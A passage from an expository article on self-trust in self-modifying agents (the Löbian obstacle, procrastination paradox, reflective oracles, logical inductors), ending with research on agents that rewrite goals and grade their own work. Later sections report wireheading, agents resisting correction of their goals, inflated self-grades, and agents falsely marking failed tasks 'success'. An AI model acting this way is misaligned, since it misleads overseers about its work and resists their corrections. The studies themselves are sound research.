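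The same problem arises for Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. It can't approve a successor that relies on the same formal system. Fallenstein and Soares add a second difficulty. The machine has to show that rewriting is better than carrying on as it is. If its system were inconsistent, carrying on might lead it to accept any plan, including the best one. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

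### Letting trust fall by one level

The simplest way to get past the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker formal system. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the reflection principle for T₀, T₂ be T₁ plus the reflection principle for T₁, and so on. Each system can prove that the one below it is trustworthy. If Monday's robot uses T₇ and Tuesday's uses T₆, step 3 is an axiom of T₇ and the proof of h → G succeeds.

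But Tuesday's robot can approve only a successor that uses T₅ or a weaker theory. After seven handovers the robot is using T₀ and can't approve any further successor in this way. Starting with T₁₀₀₀ would only postpone the problem. It is also strange that a robot that improves its program every night must accept a weaker logic each time.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff tried several ways to keep each successor's system from being weaker than the last. In one, parametric polymorphism, the robot's system uses κ for an unspecified number of levels, and each handover uses up one level. A commenter on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* argues that the robot never learns anything about κ, including whether it is smaller than assumed, and so can always approve another successor.

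Another attempt makes the levels rise, using an infinite series of systems T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each of which proves that the next is sound. If the robot uses T₀ on the first day and Tₙ after n days, it can approve a successor every day forever. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found a consistent series of this kind, but its systems are unsound, as the example of a robot that has to press a button shows.

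### The button that the robot never presses

Suppose a householder asks the robot to press a button in the hall, on any day it likes. The robot presses the button today unless it has a proof that, if it waits, it will press the button on a later day.

1. Suppose I wait today. Tomorrow I will be in the same position, with the same code.
2. Tomorrow I will either press the button or have a proof that I will press it later still.
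3. If I have a proof that I will press it later, then I will. (Reflection principle)
4. So if I wait today, I will press the button on a later day.

This is the proof the robot needed, so it waits. The same argument applies on every later day, so the robot never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, by analogy with a person who always plans to do a task later.

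In the log's terms, the robot has proved the false sentence "The goal of pressing the button at some time is satisfied". Step 3 makes this sentence provable by letting each day's robot count a later robot's proof as a press. The proof also makes the sentence false, because the robot would have pressed the button if it hadn't found the proof. FairBot's proof, by contrast, makes its conclusion true, because finding the proof leads the program to cooperate.

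If the robot uses the same system every day, and that system includes its own reflection principle, the result is unsurprising because Löb's theorem makes the system trivial. But each day's argument needs only the soundness of the next day's system, so it also works for a series of different systems in which each proves the next one sound. Every system in the series then proves that the robot will press the button, although it never does. The systems can all be consistent, because "The robot presses the button on some day" doesn't contradict any finite list of days on which the robot waited.

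Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If the systems in such a series extend Peano arithmetic and each proves that the next is sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models. A model of a system is a structure in which its axioms are true, and a nonstandard model of arithmetic has extra numbers larger than all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. In such a model, the robot presses the button on a day with one of these extra numbers, which the householder will never reach.

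The robot with falling trust does press the button. If it starts with T₇, it can wait a week, but on the eighth day it uses T₀, which doesn't prove that any later robot can be trusted, so it presses the button. A robot that uses ZFC every day, without any reflection principle, can't complete the argument, so it presses the button on the first day. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the procrastination paradox. Anyone who removes the obstacle has to make sure the paradox doesn't come back.

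A commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* objects that the robot's inference is invalid, because the argument puts off pressing the button from each day to the next without showing that the delay ever ends. If the house will stand for only a finite number of days, or if the designer builds in a deadline, the robot will eventually press the button. The objection is correct, and a deadline is an easy repair in the button case. But someone who sees the mistake can avoid it without a deadline. A person told that nobody will press the button unless she does can see at once that she should press it, even if she expects to live forever. A rule for trusting successors ought to lead to the same conclusion.

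### Trusting a successor about some goals only

A robot can safely have unlimited trust in its successors about certain kinds of sentence. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, gives a construction based on work with Paul Christiano. Number all the strings of symbols that might be proofs. The system Tₙ is Peano arithmetic plus one axiom:

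If string number n is not a proof in ZFC that 0 = 1, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

For example, T₅ has the axiom that if string number 5 is not a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then T₆ is consistent. Anyone can check a single string, and if ZFC is consistent, no string is such a proof. So T₅ proves that T₆ is consistent, T₆ proves that T₇ is consistent, and so on forever. Peano arithmetic can't prove that no string is such a proof, since that would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent. It therefore can't prove in general that each system proves the next one consistent, and this keeps the series from becoming trivial. Fallenstein proves that all the systems are sound if ZFC is consistent.

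Consistency is weaker than soundness, but it is enough for goals that require something to hold every day, provided that a calculation can check each day separately. Logicians call sentences of this form Π₁. "The house never burns down" is Π₁ if the robot's description of the world is precise enough to calculate what happens by any given day. Suppose T₆ proves this sentence although it is false. Then the house burns down on some day, and even Peano arithmetic can verify this by calculation, so T₆ also proves that the sentence is false and is inconsistent. Since T₅ proves that T₆ is consistent, it also proves that if T₆ proves the house never burns down, then the house never burns down, which is the instance of step 3 that Monday's robot needed.

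The argument doesn't work for "The robot presses the button on some day". If that sentence is false, no single day disproves it, so a consistent system can still prove it. A robot that uses Fallenstein's systems can't complete the procrastination argument, and it presses the button.

Fallenstein and Soares extend this method to rewards, as long as the robot discounts the future. Suppose a plan earns between 0 and 1 each day, uₜ on day t, and the default earns vₜ. Day t counts with a weight γₜ, and the weights have a finite sum. The claim that the plan is at least as good as the default compares two infinite sums, but it is equivalent to the following claim: for all numbers S and S′,

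Σₜ≤S γₜuₜ + Σₜ>S γₜ ≥ Σₜ≤S′ γₜvₜ.

The second sum on the left is the most the plan could earn after day S. If the rewards, the weights and their total are computable fractions, each case is a finite calculation and the whole claim is Π₁. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that agents that improve on a default can also approve similar successors when the world has the form of a certain kind of causal diagram.

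The table compares the systems on the assumption that ZFC and the systems built from it are sound, and that the robot receives every proof its rule allows it to act on.

| Today's system and tomorrow's | What today's system proves about tomorrow's | Number of handovers | When the robot presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same system, with reflection for itself | It is sound (but today's system proves everything) | Unlimited | Never |
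| ZFC and ZFC | Nothing useful | None | First day |
| T₇, then T₆, and so on down | It is sound | Seven | By the eighth day |
| Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's infinite series | It is sound | Unlimited | Never |
| Fallenstein's infinite series | It is consistent | Unlimited, for Π₁ goals | First day |

### Probabilities that are nearly right about themselves

All these robots act on proofs, but a robot that reasons with probabilities doesn't need certainty about its successors. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents work on this idea by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They show that a language can contain a symbol for its own probabilities, and that these probabilities can be right about themselves to any degree of precision, though not exactly. MIRI calls this a loophole in Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can contain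 its own truth predicate.

Let P(φ) be the probability of a sentence φ, and let P("φ") be the expression for this probability inside the language. The central principle is that for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P("φ") < b) = 1.

If the robot's probability for rain is exactly 0.7, it is certain that this probability is between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001. The principle doesn't require the robot to be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

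A small gap in the robot's knowledge of its own probabilities keeps the liar goal from causing a contradiction. Let g be the goal "The probability that this goal is satisfied is below ½", so that g ↔ P("g") < ½. If P(g) were below ½, the robot would be certain of that and therefore of g, so P(g) would be 1. If P(g) were above ½, the robot would be certain that g is false, so P(g) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(g) is exactly ½, but the robot doesn't know whether it is below ½.

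The Curry goal also becomes harmless. Let c be the goal "If the probability that this goal is satisfied is above 0.9, the stove is off", and let q be the robot's probability that the stove is off.

- P(c) can't be below 0.9. The robot would then be certain that the "if" clause is false, and so certain of c.
- If P(c) is above 0.9, the robot is certain that the "if" clause is true. Then c is satisfied exactly if the stove is off, so P(c) = q.
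- The only other possibility is that P(c) is exactly 0.9.

Since c is satisfied whenever the stove is off, P(c) can't be less than q. So P(c) is 0.9 or q, whichever is larger. A robot can give the Curry goal a probability of 0.9 and still be certain that the stove is on, whereas the original Curry argument would have proved that the stove is off.

Christiano and his colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that such probabilities exist, but their proof doesn't show how to calculate them. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows another limit. The robot must give probability 0 to the claim that its probabilities are coherent (they obey the usual laws of probability) and also obey the principle. The liar goal shows part of the reason. The robot gives a probability of ½ to g, which states that P("g") is below ½. If g were true, the principle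 would make the robot certain of g, so P("g") would be 1, not below ½. So a robot that is certain its probabilities are coherent must give a probability of at least ½ to the claim that they break the principle.

Theories of truth face a similar choice. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) divides them roughly into those that reject the axiom "if A is true, then A" and those that reject the rule that lets one infer "A is true" from a proof of A. Christiano's principle keeps a counterpart of the rule, since the robot recognizes its own probabilities once it has them. But the robot can't have a general assurance, stated in its own language, that this always works.

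The robot's beliefs again require nonstandard numbers. It is certain that P("g") differs from ½ by less than any ordinary fraction, but it assigns probability ½ to P("g") being below ½. If P("g") is below ½, the difference must be smaller than every ordinary fraction but not zero, which is possible only in a nonstandard model. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that all of the robot's probability must be on nonstandard models. Fallenstein and Soares report that this system suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as systems based on proof.

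### Reflective oracles

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same device. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) introduces it as a basis for game theory. A program can toss coins and ask the oracle whether the probability that program M outputs 1 is greater than p. Some of the oracle's answers may be random.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) gives an exact definition. For each program M, there must be a number q such that

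(probability that M outputs 1) ≤ q ≤ 1 − (probability that M outputs 0).

The oracle answers yes if p is less than q and no if p is greater than q. If p equals q, it may answer at random, with any probability of yes. When M is certain to halt with output 0 or 1, the two ends of the range are equal, and q is the actual probability that M outputs 1.

The liar goal corresponds to a program in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The program queries an oracle about whether the program is more likely to output 1 or 0, then outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer. Let q be the probability that the program outputs 1. If q were above ½, the oracle would always answer 1 and the program would always output 0, so q would be 0. A value below ½ leads to a similar contradiction. So q is ½, and the oracle has to answer 1 half the time and 0 half the time.

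Reflective oracles let agents reason about each other without an endless regress. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Each player wants to predict the other's choice, but that choice depends on what the other player expects them to do, and so on. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives all the players access to the same reflective oracle, so that they can make consistent predictions about each other.

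No program can calculate all the answers of a reflective oracle, but some of these oracles are limit computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of estimates that approach the oracle's answer probabilities. In general, the program can't calculate how close each estimate is.

A reflective oracle doesn't solve the procrastination paradox by itself. Suppose the robot finds pressing the button slightly inconvenient. It waits if the oracle answers that the probability of a press on a later day is greater than 0.99, and otherwise presses the button today. Let F be a program that simulates the robot's later days one by one and outputs 1 when the robot presses the button. If the robot never presses it, F runs forever.

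- If F's q is below 0.99, the robot presses the button every time it has the choice. F then always outputs 1, so q should have been 1.
- If q is exactly 0.99, the oracle may answer at random. With any chance of a no, the robot presses the button eventually, so F is certain to output 1 and q should again have been 1. So the oracle always answers yes.
- If q is above 0.99, the oracle always answers yes.

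So the robot waits every day, and F never outputs anything. The definition then allows q to be any number from 0 to 1, so the oracle can keep answering that the robot will almost certainly press the button.

The paradox disappears if F is certain to halt. Suppose there is a 10% chance every night that the owner sells the house and the new owner removes the button. Let F output 0 if this happens before the robot has pressed the button. Now q has to be accurate. If the robot always waited, q would be 0, so the oracle couldn't keep answering yes. If the robot always presses the button, q is 0.9, the oracle answers no, and the robot presses the button today. Discounting the future has much the same effect. Fallenstein suggested that reflective oracles might lead agents to act optimally if what happens far in the future makes little difference to utility. Some goals don't meet this condition,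 since many people would think it much worse for civilization to end in a million years than for it to continue without end.

### The self-trust of a logical inductor

Logical inductors, the betting-market procedures for mathematical claims, have a weaker kind of self-trust that they can calculate with. Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues introduced them in 2016. On each day n, the inductor gives every sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1, which serves as the sentence's probability. The prices must prevent any trader whose strategy a reasonably fast program could carry out from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

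Suppose the inductor considers what its price for φ will be on a later day m. Let I be 1 if that price is clearly above p and 0 if it is not above p. Inside a narrow band just above p, I rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The self-trust theorem says that

Eₙ(φ × I) ≳ p × Eₙ(I).

Here Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n, φ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, and ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks towards zero as n grows. Roughly, among the cases where the inductor will later be more than 90% confident of a sentence, it now expects the sentence to be true at least 90% of the time. The theorem covers any sequence of sentences that a fast program can list.

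The smooth band is there because of liar sentences. Let φ be "The price of this sentence on day m is not above p". If the price is above p, φ is false. With a sharp cutoff, an inductor unsure whether the price will be above p could not trust a later price above p at all. The band gives little weight to a price only slightly above p.

The reflection principle would let the inductor infer φ from the fact that it will later prove φ. The self-trust theorem gives it only a degree of confidence in φ, which is enough for many decisions. But the theorem describes what happens as n grows, without giving a day by which the shortfall will be small. It also covers prices rather than actions, so a robot that uses the prices still needs a sound way to choose. And a bet that the robot will someday press the button can win when the robot presses it, but can lose only if somebody proves that the robot never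 will, no matter how many days pass.

### Whether trust requires proof

The Löbian obstacle depends on the idea that trusting a successor means proving that whatever it proves is true. Some researchers have proposed weaker conditions for trust. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* considers agents that must avoid a loss, and suggests that an agent X should accept a successor Y if Peano arithmetic proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X.

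Any agent can accept itself under this rule, because it can't lose in fewer steps than itself. The rule is also safe. Suppose X never makes a move that loses at once. Then any successor that X accepts can't lose in one step, because Peano arithmetic is sound. So X can't lose in two steps, its successors can't lose in two steps either, and so on. Only the designer has to believe that Peano arithmetic is sound for this argument to work, and X never has to prove it.

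This is a good reply for goals like "The house never burns down", but not for the button. Suppose the robot may leave the button to any successor that provably presses it if the robot would. The robot meets this condition by leaving the button to itself every day, so it never presses the button.

Demski and his colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the chance and a certain range of possible modifications. They cite Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. One reason is that high probability fails the distribution condition. When "if A, then B" and A each have a probability of 0.9, B may have a probability of only 0.8.

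An agent can fail to trust its later self even if there is nothing wrong with its logic. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the robot for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the robot $100, but only if the robot would have paid on heads. A robot that has seen heads and considers only what it can still gain will refuse to pay. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, so the robot would have preferred to modify its later self to pay. Updateless decision theory avoids this conflict by choosing the response that the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance.

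Demski and his colleagues prove that an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that utility depends only on what a policy does in the end. For every policy that includes self-modification, another policy then behaves the same way without it and has the same utility, so the modification gains nothing. For example, instead of soldering its own circuits, a robot could pretend to solder them and then act as the modified robot would have acted.

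They don't find this result very satisfying, because an agent that settles its whole policy in one calculation has no later decision to trust. A more realistic agent makes each choice separately, but it can have trouble coordinating with itself. Suppose a robot has to choose twice between a green and a red button, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is 90% sure that it chooses red on the other occasion, then choosing red is worth an average of $4.50 and choosing green only $1, so it chooses red. The robot could gain by modifying itself to always choose green.

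Demski and his colleagues first ruled out such cases by assuming that the agent never gets stuck in a policy like this. They objected to their own solution because the agent then trusts its decisions because of a bold assumption that they are good, rather than because of how it makes them. They therefore looked for assumptions under which the agent reasons about its later choices. One of these, "Faith in Joint Argmax", says roughly that the agent expects to do at least as well with "whichever action turns out to be best by my calculation" as with any particular action it can name now.

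A real agent may be wrong about its later calculations. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* allows for an error of size ε in the agent's faith in its later choice and finds that the error carries over to the conclusion without growing. If that faith is off by at most 0.1 units of utility, the agent never expects to gain more than 0.1 units by modifying itself. For the agent to trust itself fully in the long run, the error has to shrink to zero as the agent learns, uniformly across all the later choices that a modification could affect. The note doesn't guarantee that it will.

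Trust in this sense is also little evidence that the agent's goals will be satisfied. Each day, a robot may put off pressing the button and have no wish to modify tomorrow's robot, even though tomorrow's robot will put it off too.

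## Design features that break the loop in working systems

The Curry argument needs several premises, and a robot can't complete it without all of them. Engineers often leave one out for reasons unrelated to paradox. For example, looking at a floor takes less work than proving that it is clean. Each feature below stops the argument about line 8, "If the goal on line 8 is satisfied, the stove is off", but also makes some useful goals impossible to state or to judge.

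### A goal language with no word for satisfaction

Suppose the robot accepts only goals built from a fixed list of readings, such as "the floor is clean", "the stove is off" and "the battery is above 80%", joined by "and", "or", "not", "if" and times of day. Line 8 isn't a sentence of this language, so the premise that the agent can have that goal is false. The diagonal lemma can't be used to construct the goal either, because the language has no word for "satisfied". In terms of Tarski's levels, every goal has rank 0.

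The designer can still get the effect of "Recharge once the goals on lines 1 to 6 are satisfied" by copying those six goals into the new goal, but someone has to update the copy whenever one of those lines changes. Copying doesn't work for "Every goal in the garden robot's log is satisfied" if nobody knows in advance what the log will contain.

The language must also have no way to describe the log. If a robot can report that "met" is written beside a line, it can state the goal "If 'met' is ever written beside line 10, the stove is off" on line 10 without using the word "satisfied". The restriction is also hard to apply to a robot that takes its goals in English, which has many ways to say that a goal is satisfied.

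### Checks on the world

Suppose instead that the robot's evaluator, the part that reaches verdicts, is a program that never derives sentences from other sentences. It checks "the stove is off" by reading a sensor. It checks a conditional by checking the first half and then, if that holds, the second. To check line 8, it must first determine whether the goal on line 8 is satisfied, so it starts checking line 8 again. It repeats this until the computer runs out of memory, without ever checking the stove.

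The Curry argument uses conditional proof, which starts from the supposition that the goal is satisfied. This evaluator has no way to make suppositions, so it can't use conditional proof. It can still judge goals that mention satisfaction without circularity. For "If the goal on line 5 is not satisfied by ten, call the householder", it checks at ten whether the goal on line 5 is satisfied.

However, it can never confirm "The house never burns down", because no finite number of readings would be enough. It also can't determine in advance whether the floor will be dry by noon if the robot mops at eleven. The robot needs a planner for that, which works by making suppositions.

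The designer can keep the planner's conclusions out of the log by making the planner and the evaluator separate programs. The planner may still work through the first four steps of the argument about line 10 and conclude that if "met" is ever written there, the stove is off. The fifth step depends on the robot writing "met" because it has proved this. But in this design only the evaluator writes in the log, and it doesn't accept proofs, so the recording principle fails.

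Separation isn't enough if the evaluator checks goals about its own marks, so it should reject such goals. For example, line 10 might instead be "If 'met' now stands beside line 10, the stove is off", while the stove is on. At first there is no mark beside the line, so the conditional is true and the evaluator writes "met". At the next check, that mark makes the conditional false, so the evaluator deletes it. The verdict changes at every check, and a planner that trusts the log will conclude that the stove is off if it reads the log while "met" is there.

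### Time limits and a third verdict

An evaluator with a time limit must return a verdict when time runs out. If it stops after a minute and returns "undetermined", line 8 gets that verdict, and the loop produces a timeout instead of a theorem about the stove.

If "satisfied" means that the evaluator returns "met", the premise that fails is "if what the goal requires is the case, the goal is satisfied". When the stove is off, what line 8 requires is the case, but the evaluator still returns "undetermined". The designer could make the program check the second half of a conditional first. It would then return "met" for line 8 when the stove is off and time out only when the stove is on, which matches Kripke's two lists.

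The timeout has to be final. Someone who sees that the evaluator hasn't returned "met" for line 8 can argue that the "if" clause is false, so the goal's requirement holds after all. If the robot reasoned this way and changed the verdict to "met", the verdict would be wrong whenever the stove was on.

Ordinary goals can time out too. If the householder asks whether any of 50,000 photographs shows the dog, "undetermined" may only mean that a minute was too short. The evaluator can detect many loops by keeping a list of the goals it is currently checking and stopping when one comes up again. This doesn't work for a loop that passes through the garden robot, unless the two robots share their lists. The designer also has to decide how the robot handles undetermined goals. Otherwise, a robot that must recharge "once the goals on lines 1 to 6 are satisfied" might run its battery flat.

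A time limit protects only an evaluator that runs checks, because versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length still apply to a robot that searches for proofs.

| Feature | Premise removed | What happens to the Curry goal | What the robot loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No word for satisfaction, and none for the log | The agent can have the goal | The robot can't state it | Goals about other goals, unless someone copies them out |
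| Checks on the world | Conditional proof | The check never ends | Verdicts on endless or hypothetical goals |
| Separate evaluator | Recording | The planner's proof doesn't produce a verdict | Verdicts on facts that it can prove but not check |
| Time limit and "undetermined" | From "the requirement is the case" to "the goal is satisfied" | It times out | Verdicts on slow goals and harmless circles |

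### Satisfaction conditions that a program can check

*A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson, 2026) describes a system from the University of Utah that combines several of these features. The agent is built around a language model and keeps separate records of its beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). When the agent receives a question, the model turns it into a goal and writes a condition for when the goal counts as satisfied. The model is instructed to prefer conditions like "ground_belief(final_answer) is known". A ground belief is a stored fact with a name and a value, so a simple program can check this condition by looking for an entry called "final_answer".

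Each step in the agent's plans also has a condition, and about 90% of these conditions take the simple form. For the rest, the system first tries to translate the condition into the logic programming language Prolog. If that doesn't work, the system asks a language model whether the condition holds. The system never relies on the model's own report that a step is complete. It also limits the number of turns in a step and how many times the agent can replan.

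A simple condition can only check whether an entry exists, so it can't express line 8. A condition like "If this condition is satisfied, the stove is off" would go to Prolog or the language model, and the design guarantees nothing about either.

The simple check also tests only whether an answer exists, not whether it is right. One question asked how many thousand hours the runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to cover the distance to the Moon at his marathon pace. In one run, the agent looked up the speed of light instead of Kipchoge's pace and answered 0.0003561723 instead of the expected 17. Either number would satisfy the condition that a final answer is known. This comes close to vacuous satisfaction, because the agent can meet the goal just by adding an entry to its own records.

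Lawton and colleagues tested the system on 53 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for assistants that search the web and use tools. Using Qwen3-8B, a small model, it answered 5 correctly (9.4%) with one attempt per question and 7 (13.2%) with three. They attribute the low scores mainly to unreliable web searches and poor tool use. They didn't run the same system with free-form conditions, so these scores don't show whether checkable conditions help.

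### Agents that can rewrite their goals

A robot that can edit its own log can also earn good verdicts by replacing "The kitchen floor is clean at noon" with "0 = 0", which is satisfied whatever happens. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when an agent would want to do this.

In their model, the agent chooses an action in the world each day and also chooses its utility function for the next day. A utility function gives everything that has happened so far a score between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later scores by a factor γ below 1. Let hₖ be the history up to day k, and let uₖ₊₁ be the utility function that the agent chooses on day k. An agent making a decision on day t could maximize the expected value of either of two sums:

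- Σₖ≥t γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₖ₊₁(hₖ), which scores each day by the utility function the agent has just chosen,
- Σₖ≥t γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ), which scores every day by the utility function it has now.

Everitt and colleagues call an agent that maximizes the first sum hedonistic. This sum cannot exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Adopting a utility function that always returns 1 is optimal for the agent because it achieves this maximum.

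An agent that maximizes the second sum gains nothing from changing how its successors score themselves, but it still needs to predict what they will do. A "realistic" agent predicts that they will follow their new goals, while an "ignorant" agent assumes that they will keep following its present policy.

For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and each day with a clean floor scores 1. The floor is clean on 80% of days while the robot's goal is a clean floor, and on 10% of days after it drops that goal. The table compares the results if the robot either keeps this goal or cleans today and adopts "0 = 0" as its goal from tomorrow.

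| Agent | Utility function for judging later days | Behavior it predicts | Value of keeping the goal | Value of adopting "0 = 0" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | It keeps following its present plan | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | It keeps cleaning | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | Its present one | It stops cleaning | 8 | 1.7 |

The hedonistic robot rewrites its goal. The ignorant robot is indifferent to rewriting its goal, so it might do so by accident. The realistic robot keeps its goal because it expects 0.8 today and, after discounting, only 0.9 from all later days combined.

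Under the general theorem for realistic agents, if the agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will also act optimally, as judged by the original utility function. The proof goes one day at a time. If a new policy would act worse in some situation that might arise tomorrow, adopting it has a lower expected value today than keeping the old one, so an optimal agent doesn't adopt it. The designer doesn't have to penalize self-modification, and the agent can still make harmless changes, such as making itself run faster.

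Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a program that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug in the interface, one command lets the program replace its utility function with "return 1". A hedonistic program uses the command, but a realistic one leaves its utility function alone because it predicts that it would win fewer games after the change.

The theorem doesn't cover the evidence the agent bases its scores on. A realistic robot whose utility depends on its camera image could hold a photograph of a clean floor in front of the lens, and the chess program could alter the board program to report wins. Realistic agents also resist correction. If the robot has stripped the varnish off the floor and the householder wants to reword line 1, the robot has a reason to prevent the change, because the new goal leads to worse results as judged by the old wording.

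The theorem also assumes perfect rationality. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that it fails for agents that sometimes choose a suboptimal action, have an inaccurate model of the world, discount the future wrongly, or start with goals that don't quite match human values. Self-modification can make such agents' performance deteriorate exponentially.

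### Programs that rewrite their own code

Some existing programs do modify themselves, but they test their changes instead of proving that they are improvements. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, describe a language-model agent that edits its own code while running, including the code that does the editing. At step t it has a policy πₜ for solving problems and an improvement routine Iₜ, and

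(πₜ₊₁, Iₜ₊₁) = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, rₜ, g), with rₜ = U(E, πₜ).

The agent updates its policy and its improvement routine, but its goal and the utility function that produces its score are inputs that stay the same. In practice the score can come from a set of problems with known answers, so the agent can't raise it just by declaring success.

In 100 trials on mathematics problems, 4% ended unexpectedly, usually because the agent had broken its own improvement routine. Performance dropped temporarily in 92% of trials, and in 14% the agent finished worse than it began. When Yin and colleagues removed all restrictions, the agent's accuracy on these problems was 90.6%, compared with 64.2% for the restricted version, mainly because it had started asking stronger models for help. A robot might similarly satisfy "The kitchen floor is clean" by hiring a cleaner.

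*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests. The system keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one to modify its own code, and tests the result on programming tasks. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on one benchmark and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another. The agents can't modify the process that maintains the archive and selects from it. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists several successors, including one that scores whole lineages of agents to guide its search.

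These systems avoid the Löbian obstacle because they never have to prove that a successor's proofs are sound. They judge a successor only by its test score, which may not predict how it will do on other tasks.

### Whether a language model's reasoning can become trivial

Most current agents use language models, which take their goals in English and so can state line 8. But there is a good argument that their reasoning can't become trivial. A contradiction makes a theory trivial only if the theory also contains all the logical consequences of its sentences, and a language model doesn't work out every consequence of what it accepts. Lawton and colleagues complain that language models often contradict what they said earlier in the same conversation, but a model that has contradicted itself about the floor can still give a sensible answer about the oven. Similarly, nearly everyone has some inconsistent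 beliefs, but few people draw arbitrary conclusions from them.

Language models don't derive consequences systematically, so complete triviality is unlikely, though they can pass sentences to theorem provers, which do. A single bad conclusion can still do harm. Whoever writes a Curry goal chooses how it ends, and the derivation has only six steps. A model that accepted those steps once, for a goal ending "the stove is off", might wrongly conclude that the stove is off and leave it on.

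A second reply is that an agent's verdicts can diverge from its goals without any paradox, and recent experiments have measured how often this happens in ordinary tasks like summarizing articles and reviewing code. None of the experiments gave a model a Curry goal, so they don't show whether a language model would accept the derivation from line 8.

### Agents that grade their own work

The simplest way for a verdict to part from its goal is for the agent to be rewarded for the verdict. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews, single-digit arithmetic and summarizing news articles. They compared three conditions:

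- Control: the model gives an answer, and its reward is the answer's true score.
- Honest: the model also grades its own answer between 0 and 1, but the reward is still the true score.
- Selfgrade: the model's own grade is the reward.

If honest work earns an average of at most r per round, where r is less than 1, a model in the third condition can earn an average of at least 1 − r more per round by always giving itself a grade of 1. Its goal is then like line 7 of the robot's log, which the robot can satisfy by writing "met" beside it.

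In the Selfgrade condition on summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy, measured by overlap with a reference summary, was about 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. The gap between grade and accuracy was smaller on tasks with clearly right or wrong answers, such as film reviews, where it was about 0.20. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can learn the task and exploit the grading at the same time.

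Separating the grade from the reward helps but doesn't make the grades accurate. In the Honest condition, where inflation earned nothing, the gap on summaries was still about 0.55. Africa and Ting also warn that more capable models might inflate their grades for other reasons, such as influencing whether a company deploys them. Their experiment can't test this, and larger models may behave differently in other ways.

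A model can also overrate its own work without being trained to. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write fixes for software bugs and rate from 0 to 10 how likely the fixes were to be correct. Tests showed which fixes worked. The researchers measured how well the ratings separated good fixes from bad ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

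When a model rated a fix shown in the user's message in a new conversation, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the model rated a fix it had written in its previous turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in the same turn. The models mostly raised their ratings for incorrect fixes, where an accurate verdict matters most. In another experiment, a model was five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files.

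Telling the model that it had written the code had little effect by itself. The bias came mainly from the code's position in the conversation and was strongest when the model had actually just written the code. A designer can therefore avoid much of the bias by starting a new conversation for the evaluation, which is an easy form of evaluator separation. Khullar and colleagues point out that developers who test an evaluator only on other people's code may overestimate how well it will judge its own code.

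### False claims of completion

The closest parallel to the robot's log is AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents handle email, payments and other personal tasks, then write "success" or "fail" in a database. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 1,879 failed runs in which the agent had written a verdict, and found that 1,425 of them (75.8%) were marked "success". The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o.

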